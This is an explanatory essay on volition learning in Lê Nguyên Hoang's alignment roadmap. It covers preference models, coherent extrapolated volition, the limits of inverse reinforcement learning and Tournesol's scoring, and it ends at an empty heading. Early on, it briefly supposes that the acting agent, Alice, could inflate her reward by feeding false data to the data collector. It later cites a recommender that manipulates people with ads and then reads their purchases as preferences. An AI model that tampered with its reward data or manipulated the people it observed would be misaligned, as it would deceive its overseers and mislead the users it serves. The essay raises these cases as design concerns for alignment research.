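# Volition learning in Lê Nguyên Hoang's alignment roadmap

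## What did Hoang want a machine to learn, and what is a volition?

Volition learning is the problem of computing a person's volition, which is what they would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals people would endorse. The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang (2018) laid out a research programme for alignment in *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*, which he revised until February 2020 and retitled *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*. An AI system that learns from clicks learns momentary preferences, which are what people pick at a given moment. Hoang wanted it to learn volitions instead. The two can differ, as when someone watches videos until two in the morning and regrets it at seven.

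The roadmap divides alignment into five jobs and gives each to a named character. Erin collects data about the world. Dave infers from her data what state the world is probably in, and Charlie scores how desirable each of the likely states is. Bob turns Charlie's scores into rewards. Alice, the only one who acts, does whatever she expects to earn her the most reward. The characters are there to aid explanation, and Hoang notes that one program might do the work of both Charlie and Dave. His main example is the recommender system, the software YouTube uses to decide what to offer a viewer next. A video about methods of suicide may be harmless to most viewers but terrible to recommend to one who is in distress, so Charlie has to score the state of the world, including who is watching, rather than the video alone. Bob's job is separate because Alice could otherwise raise her reward by feeding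 Erin false data, which would lead Dave to infer that the world was in an excellent state and Charlie to score it highly. But if Charlie's scores measure the wrong thing, accurate data and well-designed rewards will only make Alice better at pursuing it.

### What Charlie has to work with

Asking people to put a number on the state of the world would not get Charlie far. Asking which of two options they prefer is easier, and the 2020 version of the roadmap uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. If option i has the score θi and option j has the score θj, then

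P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θi − θj)))

When two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scored option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. To learn scores from a record of choices, one looks for the scores that make the record most likely under the formula. For example, if a viewer chooses the cat video over the mathematics video 73 times in 100, the cat video's score is one point higher.

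The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every option changes nothing. It also ignores when and how the person chose. If the model is trained on someone's midnight clicks, its scores reflect what that person prefers at midnight. If it is trained on answers the same person gives on a Sunday morning, after thinking about how they want to spend their evenings, the order of the options may reverse. The model can represent a volition as easily as a momentary preference, and nothing in the model shows which of them it has learned.

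Charlie also has to combine many people's scores. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of requirements that each seem fair, so Hoang relaxes these requirements. One candidate is majority judgment, which takes everyone's score for a state of the world and returns the median. The 2018 text also considers a cut-off below the median, to protect minorities. Suppose 85 people in 100 score some state of the world at 8 and the other 15 score it at 1. The median is 8, but a cut-off at the lowest tenth returns 1. Hoang leaves the right cut-off open and concedes that a 5 from John may not mean what a 5 from Jane means, since standard utility theory leaves the zero and the unit of each person's scale arbitrary. Another candidate, "virtual democracy", builds a model of each person and has the models vote, so that nobody needs to consult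 a few billion users before each recommendation. Neither method corrects the preferences it combines, so if the scores reflect what people want at midnight, the result will too.

### From a better self to "prefer to prefer"

Hoang changed his view of what the scores should measure as he revised the roadmap. In 2018, Charlie was supposed to compute moral values. Hoang thought people's current values were a poor basis for this, because psychologists keep finding inconsistencies and biases in human judgment, and people tend to react first and defend the reaction afterwards. So the 2018 text pairs each person's "current me" with a "me++", a self who is smarter, has thought about morality for much longer and has analysed all imaginable data. Hoang calls the moral superiority of me++ over current me "the fundamental claim that we should build upon".

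The support offered for this is historical. Attitudes to slavery, homosexuality and sex discrimination have reversed in the last century or so, and it would be odd if none of today's intuitions were overturned. This history strongly suggests that people's views will change, but it isn't enough to show that the later views are better. Most people think their morals improve on their great-grandparents', and they would probably think so whichever way morals had changed. The inference that the later view is better looks soundest where the old view relied on a factual mistake, because later people knew something that earlier people didn't.

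In February 2019 Hoang defined me++ differently. An improved self, "me+", improves in turn, and me++ is the limit of the series. The advantage is that no single step requires picturing a mind that has analysed everything. But such a series may cycle or diverge instead of reaching a limit, and any limit it does reach may depend on which improvement came first.

The February 2020 version moves the target much closer to the actual person. It defines volitions as what we would "prefer to prefer", and gives the example of a viewer who prefers cat videos to mathematics videos but would prefer the reverse. Hoang calls computing a given person's volitions "volition learning". Both this name and the contrast between volitions and preferences date from 2020. The 2018 text also uses the word "volition", but for the convictions of me++. The change matters in practice because a website can ask actual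 viewers which videos they wish they liked, whereas nobody can interview me++. Some of the older idea remains in the word "would", although the two ideas have different origins.

### Frankfurt's addict and Yudkowsky's boxes

"Prefer to prefer" will remind philosophers of Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" located the essence of a person in the structure of the will. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* quotes him as saying that people "may also want to have (or not to have) certain desires and motives". Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* distinguishes a second-order desire, which is a desire to have some first-order desire, from a second-order volition, which is a desire that some first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. A father might want to feel the pull of short videos, to understand what his daughter is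 up against, without wanting to act on it. He has the second-order desire but not the second-order volition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with the "wanton", who has desires but does not care which of them he acts on.

Hoang does not cite Frankfurt. For "volitions", the 2020 version cites Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which uses the word in a different sense from Frankfurt's. Yudkowsky introduces the term with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his volition is box B. Nothing is wrong with Fred's desires, and he does not object to them. He just doesn't know which box holds the diamond.

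From this small case Yudkowsky built a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, known as coherent extrapolated volition or CEV. The AI would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further in one another's company, and it would act only so far as those extrapolated wishes agree. The clause about the people we wished we were does a lot of work. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that the real motive is hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky then leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. (A recommender system has a watch history to go on, which is rather less than a readable mind.)

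The essay names three ways such an extrapolation can go badly. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, who would agree with a short-distance volition as soon as they heard the explanation but find a long-distance one incomprehensible. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the best forecast is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop rather than guess when spread and muddle are too large. He also wanted distant selves to have more power to veto than to command. For example, if our far-off successors would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it now.

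Hoang kept the general idea of CEV but combines people's volitions differently. In CEV, the extrapolated people influence one another as they grow, and strength of feeling counts, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a faint, muddled one held by 60%. Hoang extrapolates each person separately and then aggregates the results because, he argues, every me++ already knows what the others think and would gain nothing from debating them. The firm 10% would lose under majority judgment at the median, but a low cut-off would give them something like Yudkowsky's veto.

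Yudkowsky also writes that "We may want things we don't want to want", so a reader could get "prefer to prefer" from that essay alone. Hoang may have done so, but that is a guess. Either way, the 2020 wording covers two definitions, under which the same person can have different volitions.

Nadia watches cat videos every evening but would prefer to prefer mathematics videos, because she thinks they will help her pass an engineering exam. If she learns that the mathematics videos she has in mind are entertainment and cover nothing in the exam, she drops the wish and goes back to cat videos without guilt, so cat videos are what she wants when better informed. The unwilling addict, by contrast, may know every relevant fact about the drug and still crave it as much as ever, while preferring not to crave it. Information then leaves his strongest desire unchanged. Fred, in the example with the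 boxes, has no objection to his own preferences, so the "prefer to prefer" test gives no reason to hand him box B.

One can try to have both, as CEV does, by asking what people would want to want if they knew more. The order of the steps then matters. Yudkowsky's procedure first checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition, then determines what that volition favours. If a machine did this with Nadia as she is today, it would exclude the cats because of a mistake about an exam. Informing her first gives a better result, at least in her case. The safer working definition of a volition is therefore "what a person would want if better informed and after more thought", provided that "want" includes wants about one's own wants.

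### Does reflection lead to one answer?

All this assumes that the person has a volition to find. *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some can be resolved in exactly one way, as when a viewer has never compared two channels but would prefer one after a little thought or information. Some could be resolved in several ways, and nothing about the person today determines which. Others can never be resolved because the person has no common basis for comparing the options, as in the entry's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A machine can discover a volition where only one resolution is possible. Where several are possible, it can at best report them, and if it picks one, it has made the person's decision for them.

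The same entry describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn that bears on the 2019 definition of me++. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000, each more painful than the last by a barely noticeable amount. Every week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. Each step seems worth taking, yet he can end up in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. Similarly, if me++ is the result of a series of improvements, each approved by the previous self, the result could in principle be one that the first self would immediately reject. Quinn's man regrets where he ended up, but a reflective self might not, because the changes could have given it values by which it judges the result a success.

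The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) pressed this kind of worry hardest in *On the limits of idealized values*. He was attacking a theory of value on which what is good for you simply is what an idealised you would want. Hoang needs only a target for Charlie, not a theory of value, but he also relies on the idealised self's authority when he calls me++ "more right" than current me. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants the universe full of tiny mirrored machines computing something no present human could understand, and who regards a world of happy puppies as a dreadful mistake. It is unclear whether this being is wiser than Carlsmith or merely alien to him. A smaller case raises the same problem. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. If reflection includes reading it, you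 become an egoist who is glad to have read it, and if it doesn't, you stay an altruist who is glad to have been spared. Information alone does not determine whether the egoist is a better-informed version of you or someone the novel has corrupted.

So somebody has to choose what counts as improvement, and Carlsmith finds problems with each option. One could use a neutral standard such as full information, but facts don't settle conflicts between a person's desires, and any further requirement, such as empathy or a cool head, is already a value judgment. One could use whatever procedure the person now endorses, but people have conflicting views about procedures too, and some would endorse ones that keep them from correcting their present errors. Or one could use the procedure that the idealised self would endorse, but that is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed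 into living for paperclips would endorse the brainwashing.

On YouTube, a company would be estimating what viewers would want on reflection, and it has its own interest in the answer. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in people helping their friends. He thought they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He held a superintelligence to different rules, but a recommender system run by a company seems much closer to the human helper.

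Carlsmith himself allows that reflection may converge on a good deal, if not on everything. For example, none of the selves he could plausibly become wants to spend life eating bricks. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, relies on this sort of overlap and limits the AI to what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. Nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, whatever else they disagreed about. One could also bet on convergence, reasoning that if it fails, all answers were equally good anyway. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that someone with firm convictions could lose them to the arbitrary output of a procedure, so only someone undecided has nothing to lose by betting. Carlsmith ended by treating idealised selves as advisers, whom the actual person may consult and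 overrule.

Hoang offers two answers of his own, both of them modest. The 2018 text disclaims any search for an ideal morality and asks only for values "good enough" to avoid catastrophes such as global suffering or major discrimination. It also has Charlie keep a probability distribution over what each me++ would want, with no single verdict, and pass the uncertainty on to Bob, who can then reward Alice for reducing it. To build the distribution Hoang suggests combining many rough indicators, among them measures of disease burden and national happiness, so that the faults of any one do less harm. (These describe whole populations, and would tell Charlie very little about Nadia.)

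The "good enough" standard handles the galaxy-brained cases well, since avoiding catastrophe requires only the overlap between possible selves. The distribution is a weaker answer than it looks. If Nadia's volition is a fact that nobody has yet worked out, a 70% probability on mathematics is an ordinary forecast, and more evidence should move it closer to 0% or 100%. But if she could reasonably end up either way, the 70% is how often one particular procedure leads to mathematics, and no amount of evidence about her will raise it to 100%. A different procedure might give 40%. One could also assign probabilities to the procedures, but choosing those weights would require a value judgment.

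Most of this may not matter for a recommender system. The volitions that would improve YouTube are mostly close to what people already want. Asked on a Sunday, for example, they would agree at once that they'd like fewer 2 a.m. videos. Charlie doesn't need a vastly idealized Nadia to learn that, although someone has still decided that Nadia's Sunday preference outranks her midnight one. The cases get harder as volitions move further from what people currently want. Hoang expected the views of me++ to shock us, and he listed getting people to agree with their better selves as a separate "individual moral improvement problem".

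Hoang described working out a me++'s convictions as "(mostly) a prediction problem". The prediction has to rely on what the actual person did and said, because nobody has data on a person who has analysed everything. The 2018 text started with inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and the 2020 version proposed comparing the preferences people state with the ones a machine infers.

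## Can volitions be inferred from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the main technical method for inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives points for each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. IRL takes a person's actions and looks for the reward function that would explain them. Hoang calls it "a promising first step" towards inferring people's preferences, provided one can somehow separate their selfish rewards from their altruistic ones.

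To use IRL, one records what a person did and in what situation, assumes a rule that connects rewards to choices, and searches for the rewards under which the rule makes the recorded choices most likely. The usual rule is that people choose better options more often, with some noise. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s, meaning the reward it brings at once plus the rewards the person can expect later, with later ones counting for less. Then

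P(a in s) = e^(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ e^(Q(s, b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. With two options, no later consequences and σ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice suits the method well because few drivers later regret the route they took.

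It fits Nadia's evenings less well. Economists treat the noise as circumstances that she can see and the observer can't, so the video she chose at 2 a.m. was the best choice for her then. Computer scientists often treat the noise as random slips, but the formula always gives the highest value to the action a person takes most often in a given situation, so if she picks cats on 73 nights in 100, slips cannot explain the majority. IRL therefore returns momentary preferences unless the rule includes people's systematic mistakes.

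### Writing the errors in

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which Hoang cites, added two kinds of error to the rule. One is false belief, as when somebody walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. The other is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. In its simplest form, the value of a reward d days away is divided by 1 + d. By this formula, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

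The test world is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A "naive" walker does not foresee temptation, so he takes the shortest route to the cafe, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it. Given a path, the program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and weighs each by how well it predicts the path.

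In one test, the walker ate donuts on two trips and went to the cafe on one. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, whereas a version without discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54%) chose the cafe, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Better support comes from 120 people who had first seen two trips suggesting a taste for the cafe. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the walker's next path. But when Evans and colleagues left out the earlier trips and asked other people for explanations in their own words, they gave false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. People seem to recognise temptation most readily when they already know what the person wants.

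These experiments compare the program's inferences with other people's guesses, because the walkers are invented and have no volitions to check. The modeller also has to specify the possible errors in advance. If Nadia keeps watching because the next video starts by itself, and the program has no term for that, it will probably infer that she likes the videos. The modeller decided, too, that the walker's undiscounted rewards are the real preference, although somebody who cares a great deal about tonight is not obviously making a mistake.

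Even the strength of a single known bias is hard to measure from choices. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) studied people who overvalue the present and know that they do. They assumed, roughly, that some circumstances change a person's prospects without changing their present rewards. Under that assumption, the data usually determine the strength of the bias in principle, but estimates are imprecise because the assumption poorly captures reversals like the one over the $110.

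### Why more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program cannot work out people's errors from their behaviour alone, however much of it the program observes. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns goals into actions and contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). They even assume that the observer knows π perfectly, including what Nadia would do in every possible situation.

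For any reward function, some planner produces exactly this behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and output π. Nadia might long for lectures on topology and have a planner that clicks on cats regardless. Nobody would believe this, but the natural remedy, preferring simpler explanations, does not rule out every absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they find absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. In one, Nadia wants nothing and her planner just contains her behaviour. In another, she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do whatever she does, which would mean she never makes a mistake. Both consist of π plus a few lines of code, and no explanation can be much shorter than π, because it has to generate π.

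The result about reversed goals is more worrying. If we reverse all the rewards in the correct account of Nadia and replace her planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives, the two reversals cancel. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but a machine that adopted it would work towards whatever she likes least.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the account we would call reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, with supporting reasons. They argue that the reasonable account needs a lot of detail. It has to capture, for example, that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. But a complicated account may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour.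 The laws of physics are complicated too, and physicists do not give up on simplicity for that reason. If brains do contain something like goals and a planner, the reasonable account might be the shortest after all.

That objection seems right, but the reversed account would still be only a few bits longer. If reversal adds five bits, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit makes the reversed account 1/32 as probable as the unreversed one, which isn't much protection against the worst possible mistake. The objection also depends on the assumption that the brain's division into parts matches our division into goals and errors.

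Something has to be added to the behaviour, then, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a "normative assumption". People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on when a friend has made a mistake. Evidence about how a person decides might also help. They imagine a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants the money and trusts her cards, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing and his confidence suggests that he'll win. Her decision procedure would reveal which, if one could read it and knew what its parts stood for. (A watch history contains nothing of the kind.)

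### Learning the errors with a little help

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data while assuming as little as possible. They simulated agents moving around small grids, some rational and others short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. All their methods assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. One method also learned from 7,000 examples in which the agent's rewards were known. Another had no known rewards, but started with a network trained to imitate a rational agent and then adjusted it.

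They scored each method by how much of the available reward one could collect by acting on the rewards it inferred. Averaged over all the agents, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the one that started by assuming rationality scored about 86%. The same network scored 80% with noisy rationality assumed throughout and 67% with perfect rationality. Without the rational starting point, the score fell to between −4% and 3%, roughly as one would expect from the impossibility argument. A weak assumption can therefore improve inference a lot. But the network was itself an imperfect planner, and its planning errors lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it. For agents that gave in to temptation but made no random slips, an exact planner that wrongly assumed near-rationality scored 96%, against 91% for the better of the learned planners.

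Both assumptions are harder to justify for volitions. Assuming that Nadia is close to rational usefully rules out the possibility that she secretly hates everything she watches. But it doesn't distinguish a modest preference for cats from a modest preference for mathematics that a modest impulse overrides most nights, because both count as close to rational. Known rewards would help more, but somebody would first have to find out what Nadia wants in a few thousand cases, presumably by asking her.

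Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human choice, so they ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred rewards go wrong too. They cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour produced large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models produced smaller ones. This is encouraging for anyone improving the list of biases bit by bit, though it does not show when the list is good enough.

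### What IRL can recover at best

Suppose that the rule connecting rewards to choices is known and correct. Some ambiguity remains even then. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem, which is that behaviour in one fixed environment determines rewards only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number Φ(s) attached to each state. If β is the weight on the next period's rewards, one can replace r(s, a) with

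r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next state)

and the person will behave exactly as before. Each action available in state s gains the same Φ(s), and choices depend only on differences between actions.

For example, if we add ten points to the reward for everything Nadia might do in bed with her phone at midnight, and subtract the discounted equivalent from the reward for bringing the phone to bed, the predictions of her behaviour do not change. Charlie's job is to score states of the world, but Nadia's behaviour doesn't determine whether being in bed with her phone at midnight is a good state for her. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how a normalisation, such as fixing some rewards by convention, picks out one of the equivalent reward functions, which makes the estimate unique but not necessarily correct. *Fast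 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general sets of states and actions, so the ambiguity isn't limited to small grids. Observing the same person in several environments can reduce this ambiguity, but no number of environments removes the ambiguity between goals and errors.

People also learn what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who tries several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers. If we assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, copying their latest choice is enough to learn which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. If we also assume that the person chooses by the noisy rule and that their estimates approach the true rewards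 quickly enough, the frequencies of their choices reveal the rewards, once the scale is fixed. Both results require the person's behaviour to improve, so neither covers a viewer who has kept the same habit for ten years despite regretting it every morning.

A recommender system also influences the person it is observing. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to infer rewards when agents respond to one another. It aims to find rewards that lead to approximately the same responses, rather than the exact rewards. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

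### Comparing what people say with what they do

Hoang's one concrete proposal for volition learning is to supplement evidence from behaviour with elicitation, which means asking people directly for their judgments. He suggests assuming that "preferences obtained through elicitations better reflect volitions" than preferences inferred by IRL. The gap between the two sets of preferences would then help to separate behaviour that expresses a volition from behaviour that expresses only a momentary preference. He presents this as one possible approach to a neglected problem and does not test it.

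An invented example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose Nadia picks cat videos over mathematics videos 73% of the time, which gives cats a lead of 1 point in the Bradley–Terry model. When YouTube asks her which it should recommend, she favours mathematics 73% of the time, so the lead is −1. Let her clicks reflect her volition plus an impulse, and her answers reflect her volition plus a wish to make a good impression. At least two readings fit:

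| | Volition | Impulse | Wish to look studious | Clicks | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Reading B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1 | −1 |

In reading A, Nadia wants mathematics but gives in to cats. In reading B, she would mildly prefer cats even on reflection, but says she prefers mathematics because it sounds better. A million more clicks and answers would measure the +1 and the −1 more precisely, but they would still fit both readings because there are only two measured quantities and three unknowns.

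Hoang's assumption rules out reading B, in which her clicks are closer to her volition than her answers are. But "better" implies only that her volition is closer to −1 than to +1, so she wants mathematics by some unknown margin. If she picked cats 95% of the time, a lead of about 3, her volition could be anything below +1, and YouTube could no longer infer from the assumption which videos she wants. To get a definite number, one has to assume that her answers are undistorted. One also has to assume that clicks and answers are equally noisy, since the model measures each lead relative to the noise.

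A different kind of observation could distinguish the two readings, such as having Nadia choose Thursday's videos on Sunday, in private. If choosing in advance removes the impulse and privacy removes the wish to look studious, she would pick cats 27% of the time under reading A and 62% under reading B. Those two effects are assumptions too, but an experimenter can vary the delay and the privacy separately and see how her choices change.

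## Do considered judgments reveal more than clicks?

If Nadia picks Thursday's videos on Sunday, she has time to think and some distance from temptation. A considered judgment is one that someone makes after time, information or a prompt to reflect. It is only evidence about a volition, since Nadia can think for an hour and still get it wrong. Considered judgments also take much more effort to collect than clicks, which YouTube gets as people use the site. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who might need five hours of fact-checking to find the errors in a video lecture. A recommender system that relied on considered judgments would therefore have to predict nearly all of them.

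### Predicting the slow answer

Evans and colleagues tested whether a program trained mostly on fast judgments could predict slow ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, 60 more to revise it, and then another 180. In the fact-checking task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. The periods for this task were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

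The program had to predict the last probability a particular person gave. Its score was the mean squared error, the average of (prediction − answer)², so lower is better. In the table, "few" means the training data kept the slow judgment in only 3% of cases.

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgments | Estimation, few | Fact-checks, all slow judgments | Fact-checks, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
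| Pool everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Standard collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The best method cut the error by 29% on estimation and by 10% on fact-checks, compared with always predicting 50%. About two-thirds of that improvement remained when nearly all the slow judgments were missing, which is decent evidence that quick judgments can stand in for slow ones.

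Evans and colleagues also reported less encouraging results. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. People could stop early, so some "slow" judgments may have taken only half a minute. Differences between people were so hard to tell from noise that the best two-thirds of participants might all have been equally good. The pooling method performed best or nearly best even though it ignored who was answering. It therefore predicted what people in general conclude after a few minutes, while volition learning must predict what Nadia would conclude. The programs could also make little use of the questions' wording, though this would probably matter much less with today's language models.

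These were also questions of fact, so more thought about the weight of a whale should bring people closer to a known answer. Nobody has a correct answer to check against for how Nadia should spend her evenings. Evans and colleagues tried a task closer to volitions, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with them, now lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

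The last row of the table shows, however, that predicting everyone would reach the truth did much worse than predicting 50%, because people were often still unsure or mistaken when time ran out. Similarly, a machine that knew what was best for Nadia wouldn't necessarily know what she'd decide after thinking about it.

### Tournesol and the missing module

Hoang later co-founded Tournesol, a website that collects judgments about YouTube videos. Users pick two videos and move a slider towards the one they think should be widely recommended (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, *Tournesol*, 2021). They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including whether they encourage better habits and whether they are entertaining. Comparing two videos takes more effort than clicking "like", and *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), by Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues including Hoang, suggests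 that this effort may invite more thoughtful judgments. By September 2024, Tournesol's more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos, according to that month's revision of *Solidago* (2022), a paper by Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues on the site's scoring system.

The 2021 version of the site learned each user's scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Let t be the first video's score minus the second's, and let r run from 1, if the user strongly favours the first video, to −1, if they strongly favour the second. The program looks for scores that keep the total of this penalty low:

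ℓ(t, r) = ln(1 + e^(−tr))

If the first video scores one point higher than the second, the penalty is 0.31 when the user strongly favours the first and 1.31 when the user strongly favours the second. (The formula printed in the 2021 paper lacks the minus sign, which would reward scores for contradicting the user.) When the slider stays in the middle, r is 0 and the penalty is the same whatever the scores are, so judging two videos equally good has no effect on their scores. Solidago fixes this with a generalised Bradley–Terry model, in which a middle answer pulls the two scores together.

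Solidago also settles some questions that the roadmap left open, at least for Tournesol. It puts users on a common scale by comparing their scores for videos they have both judged, with the 100 most active trusted users as the reference. It then combines the scores by taking the 20th percentile instead of the median. In the earlier example of 85 high scores and 15 low ones, this would give roughly the high score, so a minority of 15% could not block a video but one of 25% could.

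In 2021, Hoang and colleagues listed volition learning as a research challenge and hoped to start work on it. Tournesol was recording how long users took to answer and how they moved the slider, to find out which ratings followed from careful thought. Three years later, none of Solidago's six modules included volition learning, and the Solidago paper's conclusion listed "learning volitions" among the remaining problems. The paper cited some work on the idea outside the scoring system, a 2023 conference paper by Mohamed Lechiakh and Alexandre Maurer called *Volition learning: What would you prefer to prefer?* The model that Fageot and colleagues proposed in 2026 combines ratings with comparisons, but it assumes a single underlying score for each item. If Nadia's quick ratings favoured cats and her careful comparisons favoured mathematics, the model would produce a compromise between them.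 It could not represent the possibility that she was expressing two different preferences.

Tournesol's main question is also not quite the one volition learning needs. Nadia may think that everyone ought to see a certain film about vaccines but have no wish to watch it herself. Her answer then shows what she wants for the public, which is useful for Charlie's job of scoring the state of the world, but it doesn't show how she wants to spend her own evenings.

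### What does a slow answer mean?

Response times may not identify thoughtful answers as easily as Tournesol hoped. Sawarni and colleagues (2025) and *ResponseRank* (December 2025) also use response times to learn preferences, but they treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. A slow answer would then suggest that the person hardly cares which option they get.

The usual justification is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options, and chooses when the balance of evidence reaches a threshold a in favour of one of them. The evidence moves towards the option they prefer at an average speed v, which is higher when the preference is stronger. In suitable units,

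P(choosing the preferred option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a gap of 2av between the scores. In the second, a weak preference (small v) and caution (large a) both lengthen the response time, so a slow answer could come from either.

Suppose Nadia's level of caution is normally a = 1 and the strength of her preference is v = 2. She takes 0.48 units of time on average and chooses her preferred option 98% of the time. If her preference weakens to v = 0.1, her average time roughly doubles, to 1.0. It also rises to 1.0 if her preference stays the same but she becomes twice as careful, with a = 2. One slow answer isn't enough to tell which change occurred, but over many answers, the nearly indifferent Nadia picks her preferred option only 55% of the time, while the careful Nadia picks it almost always.

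The position of Tournesol's slider can help explain a slow answer. If someone takes a minute and then drags the slider all the way to one side, near-indifference probably doesn't explain the delay, though an interruption might. A person who settled the question years ago will answer quickly, so a system that gave more weight to slow answers would give their considered judgment too little.

Both ways of using response times could be valid, but for measuring different things. Nadia taps the cat video within a fraction of a second, which is good evidence that she strongly prefers it at that moment. The drift-diffusion model doesn't address whether she would still prefer it after an hour's thought.

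### Giving people what they say they want

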